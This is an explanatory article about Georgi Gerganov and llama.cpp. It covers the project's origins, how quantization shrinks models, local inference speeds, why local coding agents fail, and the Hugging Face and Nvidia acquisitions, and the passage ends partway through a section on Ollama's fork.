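# Georgi Gerganov on open models, local AI and on-device inference

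## Who Georgi Gerganov is and what llama.cpp does

Georgi Gerganov is a Bulgarian programmer and the author of llama.cpp, a free, open-source program that runs large language models on a person's own laptop, desktop or phone. Most people use language models through a company's servers, but llama.cpp needs no network connection once the user has downloaded a model. Gerganov also wrote ggml, the library of mathematical routines that llama.cpp uses, and whisper.cpp, which transcribes speech. Since February 2026 he has worked at Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public site for sharing models.

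Gerganov trained in physics rather than AI research. He took a master's degree in medical physics and then went into the software industry, he told The Changelog, a podcast about software development, in March 2023. He had programmed since high school, and in his free time he wrote small projects, usually in C++, and put them on GitHub, where most open-source developers keep their code. Few other people contributed to them.

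### From ggml to Hugging Face

ggml was one of those hobby projects. It is a C library for tensor algebra, which in practice means multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Gerganov wanted it to be strict about memory and able to use several processor cores at once, and he took inspiration from LibNC, a similar library by the programmer Fabrice Bellard. Histories of the project tend to put its start in late September 2022. By Gerganov's own account it must be somewhat older, because he had already used it to run GPT-2, an early OpenAI text model, a day or two before OpenAI released its speech recogniser Whisper late that month.

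The GPT-2 experiment drew no interest when he posted it online, but that changed with Whisper. Its design was so close to GPT-2's that Gerganov reckoned he already had about 90% of the code, and whisper.cpp followed that autumn. He calls it more a reimplementation than a port. It loads the model OpenAI published but does the calculations in C instead of Python.

llama.cpp came about in much the same way. On 24 February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. GitHub's records, as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, date the creation of the llama.cpp repository to the evening of 10 March 2023. That was a Friday, which fits Gerganov's story that he wrote the first version after work on a Friday. He could be quick because ggml already ran GPT-J, an earlier model of nearly the same design, and because he had built a 4-bit compression scheme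 for Whisper. In the first README, the page that introduces a project on GitHub, he warned: "I have no idea if it works correctly". It did. The programmer Simon Willison, in *9 posts tagged “georgi-gerganov”*, a page of his weblog, recorded on 11 March that the smallest LLaMA model was running on his MacBook.

Later in 2023 Gerganov founded ggml.ai, a company to support work on the library. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and the investor Daniel Gross provided the pre-seed funding, according to *GGML*, the company's home page. On 20 February 2026 the ggml.ai team joined Hugging Face, which the home page describes as an acquisition.

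### Why a language model needed a data centre

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values, and inference means running the trained model to get output. To produce each token (a word or a piece of one), a model like the original LLaMA uses all of its weights in a series of multiplications and additions, then repeats the process for the next token. The weights therefore have to be in memory that the processor can read quickly. If they don't fit, the model runs very slowly or not at all.

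Prakash (2026) explains in *Local AI Weekly #11* that most models store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. At that size, the largest LLaMA model takes up 130 GB. The big data-centre graphics processors of early 2023 held 80 GB and the best consumer cards held 24 GB, so the model had to be spread over at least two expensive chips. Meta's release was designed for this setup. Its code depended on an extension for running across multiple processors, Willison notes, and required Nvidia hardware.

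The second obstacle was access to the weights. llama.cpp cannot run a model without them, and many companies keep theirs on their own servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights other people can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. OpenAI had released Whisper's weights, but Meta gave out the first LLaMA weights only to researchers who applied, under a non-commercial licence. Gerganov told The Changelog that he had filled in the application form and was not distributing the model.

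### How quantization shrinks a model

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. This makes the model smaller and usually faster, since the processor has less data to read for every token, but the lower precision reduces accuracy somewhat.

A simple 4-bit scheme works on a short block of weights at a time. For example, a block might contain the weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.14 and −0.06. Four bits can distinguish sixteen values, and this scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The program divides the largest weight in the block, ignoring signs, by 7 to get the block's scale, which here is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. It then divides each weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores only that number. To recover an approximate weight, it multiplies the stored number by the scale.

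| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored integer | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.14 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| −0.06 | −0.6 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.04 |

The error is at most half the scale, or 0.05 here. That is small for a weight of 0.70 but large for −0.06, which comes back as −0.10. If the first weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the scale would rise to 1.0 and the other three weights would all round to zero. To limit the effect of such outliers, the program gives each short block of weights its own scale instead of using one for the whole model.

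The program multiplies by the scale during inference. Suppose the numbers reaching these four weights are 2, 1, 1 and −1. The exact result is 2 × 0.70 − 0.32 + 0.14 + 0.06 = 1.28. With the stored integers, the program computes 2 × 7 − 3 + 1 + 1 = 13 and multiplies once by the scale, which gives 1.30. Two of the rounding errors cancel here. In a real model, each sum involves thousands of weights. Many of their rounding errors cancel too, and the error that remains makes the model less accurate.

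For memory, the arithmetic is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight to get bytes:

| Bits per weight | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights | 65 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 GB | 26 GB | 130 GB |
| 8 | 7 GB | 13 GB | 65 GB |
| 5 | 4.4 GB | 8.1 GB | 40.6 GB |
| 4 | 3.5 GB | 6.5 GB | 32.5 GB |

The largest LLaMA model takes up 32.5 GB at 4 bits per weight, but before he wrote llama.cpp, Gerganov estimated "about 40 gigs". He gave no breakdown, but the scales probably account for most of the difference. A 32-bit scale for every 32 weights adds one bit per weight, which brings the total to 5 bits per weight and 40.6 GB. Willison's quantized copy of the 7-billion-parameter model was also larger than 4 bits per weight would allow, at 4 GB. Newer versions still have this overhead. A sample benchmark in the current README from ggml-org, the GitHub organisation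 that maintains the code, lists a nominally 4-bit model with 1.54 billion parameters at 886 MiB, or about 4.8 bits per parameter. Inference also needs some memory beyond the weights, mainly to cache intermediate results from the conversation so far.

By either figure, a MacBook with 64 GB of memory could hold a model that needed more than one data-centre processor at 16 bits, which was what mattered to Gerganov.

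llama.cpp now offers quantization at levels from 1.5 to 8 bits, and users can download ready-made files in GGUF, the format that the project introduced in August 2023. It can also split a model that is too big for the graphics card, leaving part of it in the computer's ordinary memory. One user on X reported in November 2026 that a 35-billion-parameter coding model produced 62 tokens a second on a card with 8 GB of memory, up from about 35, with a new script for tuning that split. Even at 4 bits such a model takes 17.5 GB, so more than half of it must have sat outside the card. The speed is possible because the model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only a fraction of its weights for any one token.

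### How widely people use llama.cpp

Nobody knows how many people run llama.cpp. It requires no account, and the team promises on the project's official site, *AI that lives on your computer*, that the program collects no telemetry. Many users have never heard its name because it runs inside another application.

The available figures measure developers' interest. Trendshift's *ggml-org/llama.cpp*, a page that tracks the project's popularity, lists 135,200 stars (bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like), 22,900 forks (developers' own copies of the code) and 1,742 contributors as of 15 November 2026. The repository had about 93,700 stars in late January, so the count grew by about 44% in under ten months. The project's maintainers also accepted 1,412 sets of code changes in the 61 days to mid-November.

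The software that other people have built on llama.cpp is a better sign of its reach. ggml-org lists more than thirty applications in the README, and each must state clearly that it depends on llama.cpp to be included. Among them are Ollama and LM Studio, two of the best-known programs for running models at home, as well as GPT4All, Jan, Mozilla's llamafile and PocketPal AI. Some are open-source and others, like LM Studio, are proprietary, which llama.cpp's permissive MIT licence allows. Prakash, who writes a weekly newsletter on local AI, calls llama.cpp "the engine under almost everything local". This is a journalist's shorthand rather than a measurement, but the list makes it plausible.

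The range of hardware has grown just as much since the first version, which targeted a MacBook. ggml uses components called backends to adapt to different kinds of hardware. It now has backends for Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips, Huawei's Ascend processors, the graphics chips in many Android phones, and web browsers. Engineers call phones and laptops edge devices, meaning machines at the user's end of the network. But the same program also runs on data-centre processors, and ggml-org gives its goal as inference "locally and in the cloud", so whether llama.cpp is local AI depends on who controls the machine it runs on.

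Version 1.0.0 came out on 13 November 2026. For years before that, the developers had only numbered each build, and the numbers had reached the thousands. Version 1.0.0 removed 36 outdated functions and added an option to store the conversation cache as 8-bit values instead of 16-bit ones. Version 1.1.0 followed within two weeks.

### Where Gerganov speaks, and where the team does

Gerganov's code is widespread, but he has said little in public about what it is for. His first podcast appearance, a Changelog interview in March 2023, is still the only long interview on record. He gave it within days of releasing llama.cpp, when he had another job and had not yet started a company.

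The rest is short and scattered across GitHub posts, comments on the technology forum Hacker News, and posts on X. The GitHub post "Inference at the edge", also from March 2023, has stayed relevant longer than most, and the README still lists it as reading for would-be contributors. Gerganov seems to rarely say things that an outsider would want to quote. Of the nine entries on Willison's page, which run from March 2023 to June 2026, two consist of Gerganov's own words. Both date from 2026 and concern the practical side of getting local models to write code. In the later one, a Hacker News comment, he mentions spending much of his working time reviewing other people's code.

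Besides these personal texts, the team publishes a growing amount of writing, including the ggml.ai home page, the llama.cpp site, the current README, and announcements of releases and deals. Some of it is probably close to Gerganov's own view. The home page states a preference for a small, simple codebase without third-party dependencies, which Gerganov also described to The Changelog as his own. The llama.cpp site is harder to attribute. Its line "Run frontier AI entirely on your machine" is a sales pitch, very different in tone from the earlier README, whose author wasn't sure that the program worked.

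*llama.cpp v1.0.0* (Bevenius, 2026) presents the new version as software for everything from consumer machines to "high-end enterprise servers". Gerganov is one of two co-authors, which shows that he endorsed the article but not which sentences he wrote.

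## What Gerganov says about running models on your own hardware

Gerganov had only recently changed his mind about AI when he wrote llama.cpp. He told The Changelog in March 2023 that he had been a "non-believer" until Whisper came out in September 2022. He used to wonder why people wasted so much effort on neural networks, a view he blamed on his own ignorance of the details. By the time of the interview, he found the technology hard to ignore because it seemed to work. One of the hosts remarked that he sounded less excited about llama.cpp than the people posting about it online.

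Gerganov preferred Whisper because, he said, it solves a well-defined problem and solves it well. When he turned to text generation, he began a sentence about what he personally hadn't seen yet, then dropped the subject. He said of llama.cpp, "I'm mostly doing it for fun." He was about as casual in his argument for running models locally, saying that big corporations produced and held most of the interesting models, so being able to run them on consumer hardware sounded interesting. Later that month he combined LLaMA, Whisper and the Mac's built-in speech command into an assistant he could talk to with no network connection. Willison recorded the demonstration on his weblog.

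Gerganov said that every extra installation step pushes people away, so a user should be able to copy the code, type one command and have it running. whisper.cpp came to about 10,000 lines. He admitted that avoiding dependencies means a C programmer has to write or do without many things that a Python programmer can install with one line. He was also avoiding graphics processors (GPUs) because Nvidia's CUDA and similar frameworks take time to learn. He called ggml a "beginner level framework" and advised anyone building a production-quality product to choose an established one, though many companies have since used ggml in such products.

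### Twenty hours against five minutes

Jerod Santo, one of the interview's hosts, said that OpenAI's Python version of Whisper had taken about 20 hours to transcribe an episode of the podcast on his Mac. He said whisper.cpp transcribed the same episode in four or five minutes, which is roughly 240 to 300 times as fast.

A few minutes earlier, Gerganov had warned that people were not comparing the two programs on equal terms. OpenAI's version used beam search by default, which keeps several candidate transcripts at each step and picks the best at the end. His own used greedy decoding, which takes the most likely next word at each step. Greedy decoding takes much less computation but can give a worse transcript.

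The caveat is fair, but it can't explain most of the gap. Beam search with five candidates multiplies the work of generating text by about five, but it adds nothing to the other heavy part of the job, analysing the audio. Gerganov thought the Python code wasn't using the M1 chip's resources, while his program passed its largest multiplications to Apple's own fast routines. Santo also said he might have been running the Python version wrongly, and he didn't give the model size for the second run. So the episode doesn't reliably show how much faster whisper.cpp was, though it is good evidence that the program made transcription practical on a Mac in 2022.

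### A guess about CPUs

Towards the end, Gerganov said it was still not a great idea to run these models on a laptop, because it wasn't efficient enough yet. But he said computing power was growing exponentially and models were shrinking just as fast, so maybe in one year an ordinary CPU could do what then took a modern GPU. "I guess. I don't know," he added.

Models ran slowly on small devices at first. In the days after llama.cpp came out, users ran the smallest LLaMA model on a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's single-board computer, at about 10 seconds per token, and on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, according to updates Willison (2023) added to *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*. At those speeds, a 100-token reply would have taken about 17 minutes on the Pi and 43 on the phone.

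Memory speed was an obstacle to half of the forecast. When a computer generates text for a single user, its arithmetic units sit idle most of the time while weights load from memory, as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy explained in a post that Willison quotes. Karpathy compared Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU, with a MacBook that has Apple's M2 chip. The A100 can do roughly 200 times as much arithmetic per second but reads memory only about 20 times as fast, so the MacBook should be about 20 times slower rather than 200. This explains why llama.cpp surprised people. It also means that more computing power does little for a chip limited by memory speed, so a CPU could catch up within a year only if models of equal quality became some 20 times smaller.

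The guess was more accurate for speech. In August 2024 Willison transcribed a recording of 10 minutes and 41 seconds with a program built on whisper.cpp. A medium-sized Whisper model took 1 minute 49 seconds on his laptop's CPU and 1 minute 8 seconds on its GPU. With the smallest model, he noticed no difference between the two. For language models, Gerganov himself has chosen hardware with powerful GPUs, which both of the machines he said he was using in 2026 have.

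### The manifesto

"Inference at the edge", the GitHub post that llama.cpp's maintainers recommend to contributors, is the closest thing to a founding statement. The project's README links to it at the top as "Manifesto" but doesn't repeat its argument.

A speaker at the open-source conference FOSDEM may have paraphrased Gerganov. In a recording published by FOSDEM (2025), he likened a GitHub post by Gerganov to the 1991 email in which Linus Torvalds announced Linux. He summed up the post's principles roughly as doing the thing mostly for fun, keeping it simple, and showing what true engineering looks like. But he didn't name the post, and the automatic captions garble even Gerganov's name. The summary would also fit the Changelog interview equally well, so it is weak evidence.

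The ggml.ai home page, *AI at the edge*, is similarly playful. The team writes that it built ggml "in the spirit of play", and it encourages contributors to try crazy ideas. It promises high performance on commodity hardware but doesn't claim on the page that local models are as good as other models.

Programming was an early use of local models. An older llama.cpp README lists p1, a code completion engine "at the edge", and the maintainers later released plugins that complete code in Vim and VS Code. Mistakes matter less in code completion, because the model suggests only a few words and the programmer can ignore them. Gerganov's two comments from 2026 are about coding agents, which have to read files, run commands and edit code over many steps.

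### Why local coding agents fail

On 30 March 2026 Willison quoted Gerganov on why people struggle to get local models to work well with coding agents. Gerganov argued that most of the trouble comes from the software around the model, and that users don't realise it.

A request to an agent passes through several programs. The user types a task into a client. The harness, the software that turns a model into an agent, adds instructions, descriptions of the available tools and perhaps some files. A chat template then converts these messages into one string, with special markers to show where each message starts and who wrote it. The inference engine, which might be llama.cpp, runs the model on the string. The harness then searches the output for commands, carries them out, appends the results and repeats the process.

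Different people write these pieces. The model's developer supplies the template, somebody else may convert and quantize the weights, and the engine and harness often come from two other groups. A mistake in one piece rarely stops the program. For example, if the template puts a marker in the wrong place, the model reads text in a format it didn't see in training and usually still answers, but less well. In an agent, one slightly bad answer becomes part of the prompt for the next step. Gerganov concluded that what a user observes is very probably "still broken in some subtle way".

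Willison later ran into a clear example with Qwen3.8, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its developers had set its reasoning effort to the highest level by default, while LM Studio, the application he was using, limited the context (the text a model can handle at once) to 8,192 tokens by default. Either setting might be reasonable alone, but together they made the model use up its whole context thinking about the most mundane requests. Someone unaware of these defaults would probably have blamed the model.

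This argument could be used to excuse any bad result. A local model that fails at a task may have a broken template, or it may just be a weaker model. One can tell by running the same open-weight model on the same task with the same harness, once on the developer's own servers and once at home. If only the local copy fails, Gerganov's diagnosis is right for that case. He offered no such measurements in the passage that Willison quotes, but he has an unusual vantage point, since bug reports from every part of the chain tend to reach llama.cpp's maintainers.

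### Gerganov's own setup

Gerganov rarely gives an opinion on a particular model. His contributions on new releases have mostly been technical, such as adding support for Cerebras-GPT to ggml in March 2023. When OpenAI published the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, llama.cpp's maintainers worked with Nvidia to support its 4-bit number format directly, according to the project's README, and published a guide to running it. The discussion under the guide is mostly settings, error messages and speed measurements, some of them addressed to Gerganov by name, rather than opinions on the model's quality.

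In June 2026, Gerganov wrote on Hacker News that he could "100% attest" that Qwen3.6-27B was a very capable local model for coding (quoted in Willison, 2026). He was replying to Vicki Boykis's article *Running local models is good now*. He had used the model almost daily for a month and a half, on a computer with Apple's M2 Ultra chip or another with an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card. He had therefore started using it at about the beginning of May, within about two weeks of its release.

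He used it for "small mundane tasks" on the ggml projects, "nothing really impressive". He thought he would use it much more if code review took up less of his time.

His harness fits what he said in March. He runs an agent called pi "with everything stripped" and a short system prompt to match his style. This removes much of the chain that he blamed for other people's failures, and he knows the inference engine better than almost anyone. His good results are evidence that the model can do useful work, but weaker evidence that someone who installs a popular application and keeps the defaults will have the same experience.

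### Whether the model fits, and how fast it can run

At 4.5 bits per weight, 27 billion weights take up 27 × 4.5 / 8 = 15.2 GB. The file Willison downloaded for *Qwen3.6-27B* (2026) was slightly larger, at 16.8 GB. The unquantized model is 55.6 GB, too large for the RTX 5090's 32 GB of memory, but the quantized model fits with about 15 GB to spare for the conversation cache. Apple sold the M2 Ultra with at least 64 GB, which the CPU and GPU share, so that machine could hold either model.

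The file's size also limits speed. Qwen3.6-27B is a "dense" model, meaning that it uses all its weights for every token. The computer therefore has to read about 16.8 GB per token, so its maximum speed is its memory bandwidth divided by that number. The M2 Ultra reads 800 GB per second, according to the Hacker News user mrb, who explained the chip's speed the same way. That limits it to about 48 tokens per second. Nvidia specifies 1,792 GB per second for the RTX 5090.

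| Hardware | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Most tokens per second from a 16.8 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (data centre) | 1,935 | 115 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 1,792 | 107 |
| Apple M2 Ultra | 800 | 48 |
| Desktop CPU with DDR4-6400 memory | 102 | 6 |
| MacBook with basic M2 chip | 100 | 6 |

Real speeds are lower, because the computer also has to read the conversation cache and do the arithmetic. At about 6 bits per weight, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 takes up 22 or 23 GB, which puts the limit on an RTX 5090 a little under 80 tokens per second. One owner of that card, quoted by the software company Quesma, got a steady 50 with a context of 123,000 tokens. Willison measured 24.74 tokens per second in April. His test, an illustration written as code, ran to 6,575 tokens and took 4 minutes 25 seconds, so even a comfortable reading speed can mean a long wait for long outputs.

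The limit applies only to generating text. When a computer processes a prompt, it can handle many tokens in each pass through the weights, so arithmetic speed matters more and processing is much faster. In the sample benchmark in the llama.cpp README, a small model processes its prompt at about 5,765 tokens per second and generates text at 198. Agents send long prompts, so they depend on both speeds.

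The table also shows who can do what Gerganov does. His graphics card has nearly as much bandwidth as the A100, Karpathy's example of data-centre hardware. On the basic MacBook, or on a desktop computer without a good graphics card, the same model would generate at most six tokens per second.

### How good local models are, and what they cost

The models have shrunk, as Gerganov expected. Qwen's developers say that Qwen3.6-27B beats their previous open flagship, Qwen3.5-397B, on all the major coding benchmarks, though its full files take up only 55.6 GB, compared with 807 GB for the older model. Willison called these "big claims". If they're right, a model that fits on a gaming card has replaced, within one generation, a model that needed a rack of expensive hardware.

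The new model needs less memory than the older one but isn't faster. The older model is a mixture of experts that uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, while the new one is dense and uses all 27 billion, so it has to read more data per token. Qwen also offers a mixture-of-experts version with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. Quesma found it three times as fast as the dense model but preferred the dense one because it would rather have a third as much code of higher quality.

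This evidence doesn't show how far local models are behind the best closed ones. Qwen compared one of its own models with another, using benchmarks it chose, and Gerganov was describing chores. There is also reason to expect a gap to persist, because whatever improves a 27-billion-parameter model can usually improve a larger one too, and a company with a data centre can run both. At 5 bits per weight, a 32 GB card holds about 50 billion parameters, with no memory left for a conversation. Enthusiasts get round this limit by connecting several machines. At a panel reported by AI Engineer (2026), Alex Cheema, who runs the local-inference company EXO Labs, described going from a large Llama model on two MacBooks to Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra on four Sparks, which are small desktop AI computers. That is still local inference, but it takes more hardware and setup than Gerganov's one command on one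 laptop.

Whether running models locally saves money is less clear. A speaker on the same panel said that spending levels off with owned hardware, instead of growing with every token. But the hardware can be expensive, and electricity is extra. A computer that draws 600 watts and writes 50 tokens per second needs about five and a half hours and 3.3 kilowatt-hours to write a million tokens. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 67 cents. A data centre uses its hardware more efficiently because it can read the weights once for many customers' requests, using arithmetic units that sit idle when one person uses a model at home. An older essay, Interconnects' *Local LLMs, some facts some fiction*, describes competition driving the price of hosted open-weight models towards zero. If so, saving money is a weak reason to run the same model at home, except for people who already own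 the computer or keep it busy.

Phones and laptops have further limits. Baseten's *3.5 Local Inference* lists poor cooling, battery drain and the wide variety of hardware to support, and notes that typical users have older devices than AI enthusiasts do. Baseten sells hosted inference, so it has an interest in stressing these limits, but they are ordinary facts about small devices. Academic work on such devices concentrates on much smaller models than the one Gerganov uses, typically under 10 billion parameters (Abstreiter, Tarkoma and Morabito, 2025, *Sometimes painful but promising*). Gerganov has said little about phones. In 2023 he mentioned, without elaborating, that other people were making iPhone apps with whisper.cpp.

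### Privacy

Abstreiter and colleagues name better privacy among the potential benefits of running models on a device.

 

Gerganov didn't bring the subject up in the Changelog interview or in either of his 2026 comments as Willison quotes them. The ggml.ai home page doesn't mention it either. The promise that llama.cpp collects no telemetry comes from the team's product site. Gerganov does start his coding agent with an "offline" switch, but he mentions it as part of keeping the harness light.

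The software gives users privacy whether or not Gerganov talks about it, because a prompt that never leaves the machine can't end up in a company's logs. This holds only if everything runs locally. An agent with web search still sends its queries to someone else's server, even if the model runs on the user's own machine.

In 2023, the hosts of The Changelog talked about running models without relying on other people's clouds. One host said the best part was being able to play by your own rules, with no API and no rate limits, and asked whether the others agreed. The reply, apparently from Gerganov, was that you don't even need heavy hardware, which is expensive and hard to maintain.

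## What Gerganov says about openness and corporate ownership

In 2023 Gerganov complained mildly that big companies held most of the interesting models. By 2026 he had a firmer view that local AI needs a software layer for running models that isn't tied to any chip maker. He put this most clearly in a post on X about Nvidia's plan to buy his employer, Hugging Face. He wrote that being "hardware-agnostic" is one of llama.cpp's most important qualities, and that an independent platform of this kind is crucial if people are to adopt local AI quickly.

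Software stays neutral between chipmakers only if people keep working on it. A graphics chip runs small programs called kernels, and a kernel written in Nvidia's CUDA doesn't run on an Apple chip. ggml hides this difference from application developers. Their code can call a matrix multiplication, for example, and the backend for the user's chip runs it with its own kernels. People have to write and tune these kernels for every backend. When a new model needs a new operation, it may run fast on one company's chips well before it does on another's. So it matters who pays the people who do this work, which changed once in 2026 and may soon change again.

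### Joining Hugging Face

The ggml.ai team announced on GitHub on 20 February 2026 that it was joining Hugging Face. The main reason is in the announcement's title, which Willison reused for his note: *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* (2026). The team promised that the projects would stay open source, that the community would continue making the decisions, and that Gerganov and his colleagues would keep maintaining the code full-time. ggml.ai gave its software away and had started with money from two investors, so salaries from a larger company probably solved a funding problem.

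A Hugging Face engineer who wrote about the move the same day, in *GGML and llama.cpp join Hugging Face* (2026), attributed the announcement to Gerganov. But it was a team text, so its most ambitious line, about making "open-source superintelligence accessible to the world", may not be his. In the X post, he wrote of "the most exciting technology of our lifetime" and of making it available to everyone, which is still much more enthusiastic than his position as a "non-believer" in 2022.

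The team also set two technical aims, one of which was closer integration with transformers, Hugging Face's widely used Python library for running and training models. llama.cpp can't run a new kind of model until somebody has rewritten the model's design for ggml, which takes time and can introduce mistakes. Willison hoped that closer integration would make new models work with ggml from the day of release. In September, Hugging Face announced in *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (Sun, 2026) that Python developers could load files in GGUF, llama.cpp's format, into transformers and run them efficiently. This makes the format useful to more people but doesn't by itself speed up llama.cpp's support for new models.

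The second aim was better packaging. Willison noted that the team had mostly left this to applications such as Ollama and LM Studio, though ggml-org did release LlamaBarn, a menu-bar app for Macs, in 2025. The llama.cpp site now has a one-line installer, which is close to the single command Gerganov wanted in 2023. It also has a plugin, kept in Hugging Face's GitHub account, that lets pi, the coding agent he uses, find a local model without any configuration.

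When the team announced the move, some people objected that nobody had discussed it in public first, that it put the project under US jurisdiction, and that companies had taken over open-source projects before.

The lack of discussion is awkward given the promise of community decisions, but it doesn't directly contradict that promise. Contributors can help decide what goes into the code, while the owners of a private company decide whether to sell the company. Hugging Face is a New York company (Fortune, 2026), so the US government could in principle restrict what it hosts or whom it serves. Such restrictions would hurt the website and the paid staff more than the code, which people all over the world have already copied.

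The worry about takeovers was harder to assess in February. Hugging Face had no chips to sell and had good reason to want models to run on as many kinds of hardware as possible, whereas Nvidia sells chips and so has different interests.

### Nvidia's agreement

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the company had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. Gerganov's post opens by saying that Hugging Face "has been acquired by NVIDIA", but the deal had not closed. As of 4 December the companies still expected to close it in the first half of 2027, and regulators had yet to clear it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to a programme that gives employees equity as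 an incentive to stay.

The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, attributes this to a Reuters story with two unnamed sources. The question is more about Hugging Face's website than llama.cpp, but the two are hard to separate in practice because even a neutral inference engine needs model files, and most users get their GGUF files from that site.

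Huang pledged that Hugging Face will stay open to models from every developer, keep supporting different clouds and different makers' chips, and not require Nvidia hardware. Nvidia could keep these promises and still give its own chips new features first, because they guarantee access but not equal performance. EconoTimes describes a stronger commitment, that Hugging Face would not prioritise Nvidia's hardware over competing chips. Huang doesn't mention llama.cpp or ggml in his post.

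Such pledges also depend on who runs the company. Huang left as chief executive on 12 November and returned on 1 December. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, said the changes hadn't derailed the plan.

### Gerganov's case for the deal

Gerganov's post is more specific than Huang's about the software. He wrote that Nvidia's engineers had been contributing to llama.cpp for more than a year and had supplied hardware for development and testing. Work on all the backends, he said, would continue as usual, "driven and shaped by the community" and open to anyone who wanted to join. He believed Nvidia's support would make the project's long-term goals easier to achieve.

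One sceptic pointed out that Gerganov was bound to sound excited, since Hugging Face had bought his company in February and Nvidia was now buying Hugging Face. The objection is fair, because an employee commenting on the sale of his employer isn't free to say everything he thinks, and the post would probably read much the same if he had private doubts. Its claims about past contributions are better evidence than its claims about the future, because anyone can check them against the project's public history.

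Critics expect ownership to change Nvidia's behaviour even if nobody plans it. One of them, quoted by Fortune (2026) on the day of the agreement, said Hugging Face would remain a gatekeeper but would be "unnaturally incentivized to favor Nvidia and disfavor Nvidia's competitors". In llama.cpp's case, they fear that support for AMD, Apple and Intel chips will slowly get worse.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to favor open-weight models. Several of its largest customers are designing their own chips. People who download open models, however, usually run them on Nvidia's GPUs, as Fortune (2026) explained a week before the agreement. Replying to Gerganov's post, Gerardo Delgado, a product director at Nvidia, said his team's goal was to grow local AI.

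By this argument, Nvidia has a reason to want more people running models at home, but no reason to help them do so on a Mac. Nvidia also has real competition in local inference. Gerganov switches between an Apple computer and one with an Nvidia card, and good Apple support makes it easier for the next buyer to choose the Apple. Nvidia's interest in growing the market is compatible with its interest in selling its own hardware while the market is small and growth is its main aim, but the two conflict once the market is large enough to be worth competing over.

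A user who answered the critics gave two other reasons for optimism. The first was that llama.cpp became popular without Nvidia or Hugging Face, because people wanted to run models on the devices they had. The second was that AI coding agents are making it easier to adapt software to new chips, so others could more readily maintain a backend that Nvidia neglected. According to one of its contributors, llama.cpp only began accepting AI-written code in the summer of 2026. The project still bans AI-written bug reports and descriptions of changes.

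### Support for rival chips since September

So far there is no sign of neglect. ggml-org's *Release v1.0.0* describes performance work across many of ggml's backends. Version 1.1.0, from late November, extended support for NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format, but also made ggml faster on AMD and Apple GPUs, according to Local Model Watch's *ggml v1.1.0リリース* (2026).

On 26 November ggml-org published a dashboard of llama.cpp's speed on AMD hardware. It shows how fast each build processes prompts and generates text with a choice of models and quantizations, as angt (2026) explains in *Introducing the llama.cpp benchmark dashboard for AMD Ryzen and Radeon*. Anyone could see if a new build ran slower on AMD chips, and the test procedure and raw results are also public.

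The dashboard covers only two products so far, the Radeon 8060S and the Radeon AI Pro R9700S, according to the Japanese news site らぼまる in *llama.cpp×AMD、Hugging Faceでベンチマーク公開* (2026). It would also miss a decline relative to Nvidia, which is the more likely kind. If new kernels made Nvidia's chips 30% faster and AMD's no faster, a chart of AMD's speeds would show a flat line. Showing the gap would require running the same models and builds on comparable Nvidia cards and plotting the results together.

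According to the llama.cpp site, the program is optimised for any hardware, with the "same hand-tuned kernels for every GPU and CPU". That can't be literally true, since the backends need different kernels. Of the sixteen kinds of hardware pictured below the claim, nine are Nvidia's, three are Apple's, two are AMD's, one is Intel's and one is a generic CPU. The selection may just reflect what people own.

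None of this is much evidence of how Nvidia will behave as an owner, because it isn't one yet. While the Justice Department is asking whether the deal would hurt rivals, both companies would be foolish to let AMD support get worse, whatever they plan to do later.

Nvidia's competitors can also protect their own interests to some extent. AMD, Intel and Apple all gain if popular software runs well on their chips, and any of them could pay engineers to work on its own backend, as Nvidia does. But llama.cpp's maintainers would have to review and accept that code. How quickly they do so may be a better early warning than any benchmark. Reviews currently seem to be fast. One contributor wrote in the discussion of Gerganov's post that first reviews sometimes arrive within five minutes, and that two people had reviewed and accepted one of the contributor's own changes in 42 minutes that day. The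 same contributor credited Gerganov with motivating people by giving them responsibility instead of guarding it.

### Ollama's fork

If Nvidia did let support for other companies' chips fall behind, developers could fork llama.cpp and develop their copy separately. The MIT licence allows this as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence is the project's strongest legal protection, because no owner can withdraw the versions already published. The dispute between Gerganov and Ollama gives some idea of how well this protection works in practice.

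Ollama began as a layer on top of llama.cpp and later built its own engine directly on a modified ggml. *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Ollama*, a hostile Sleeping Robots article from April 2026, says Ollama gave stability as its reason, because llama.cpp changes quickly and breaks things, and Ollama's business partners need reliability. A researcher who had talked to Ollama's developers at a conference in 2025 recalled them explaining that each time they updated llama.cpp to support a new model, an old one might stop working, and some partner would be furious.

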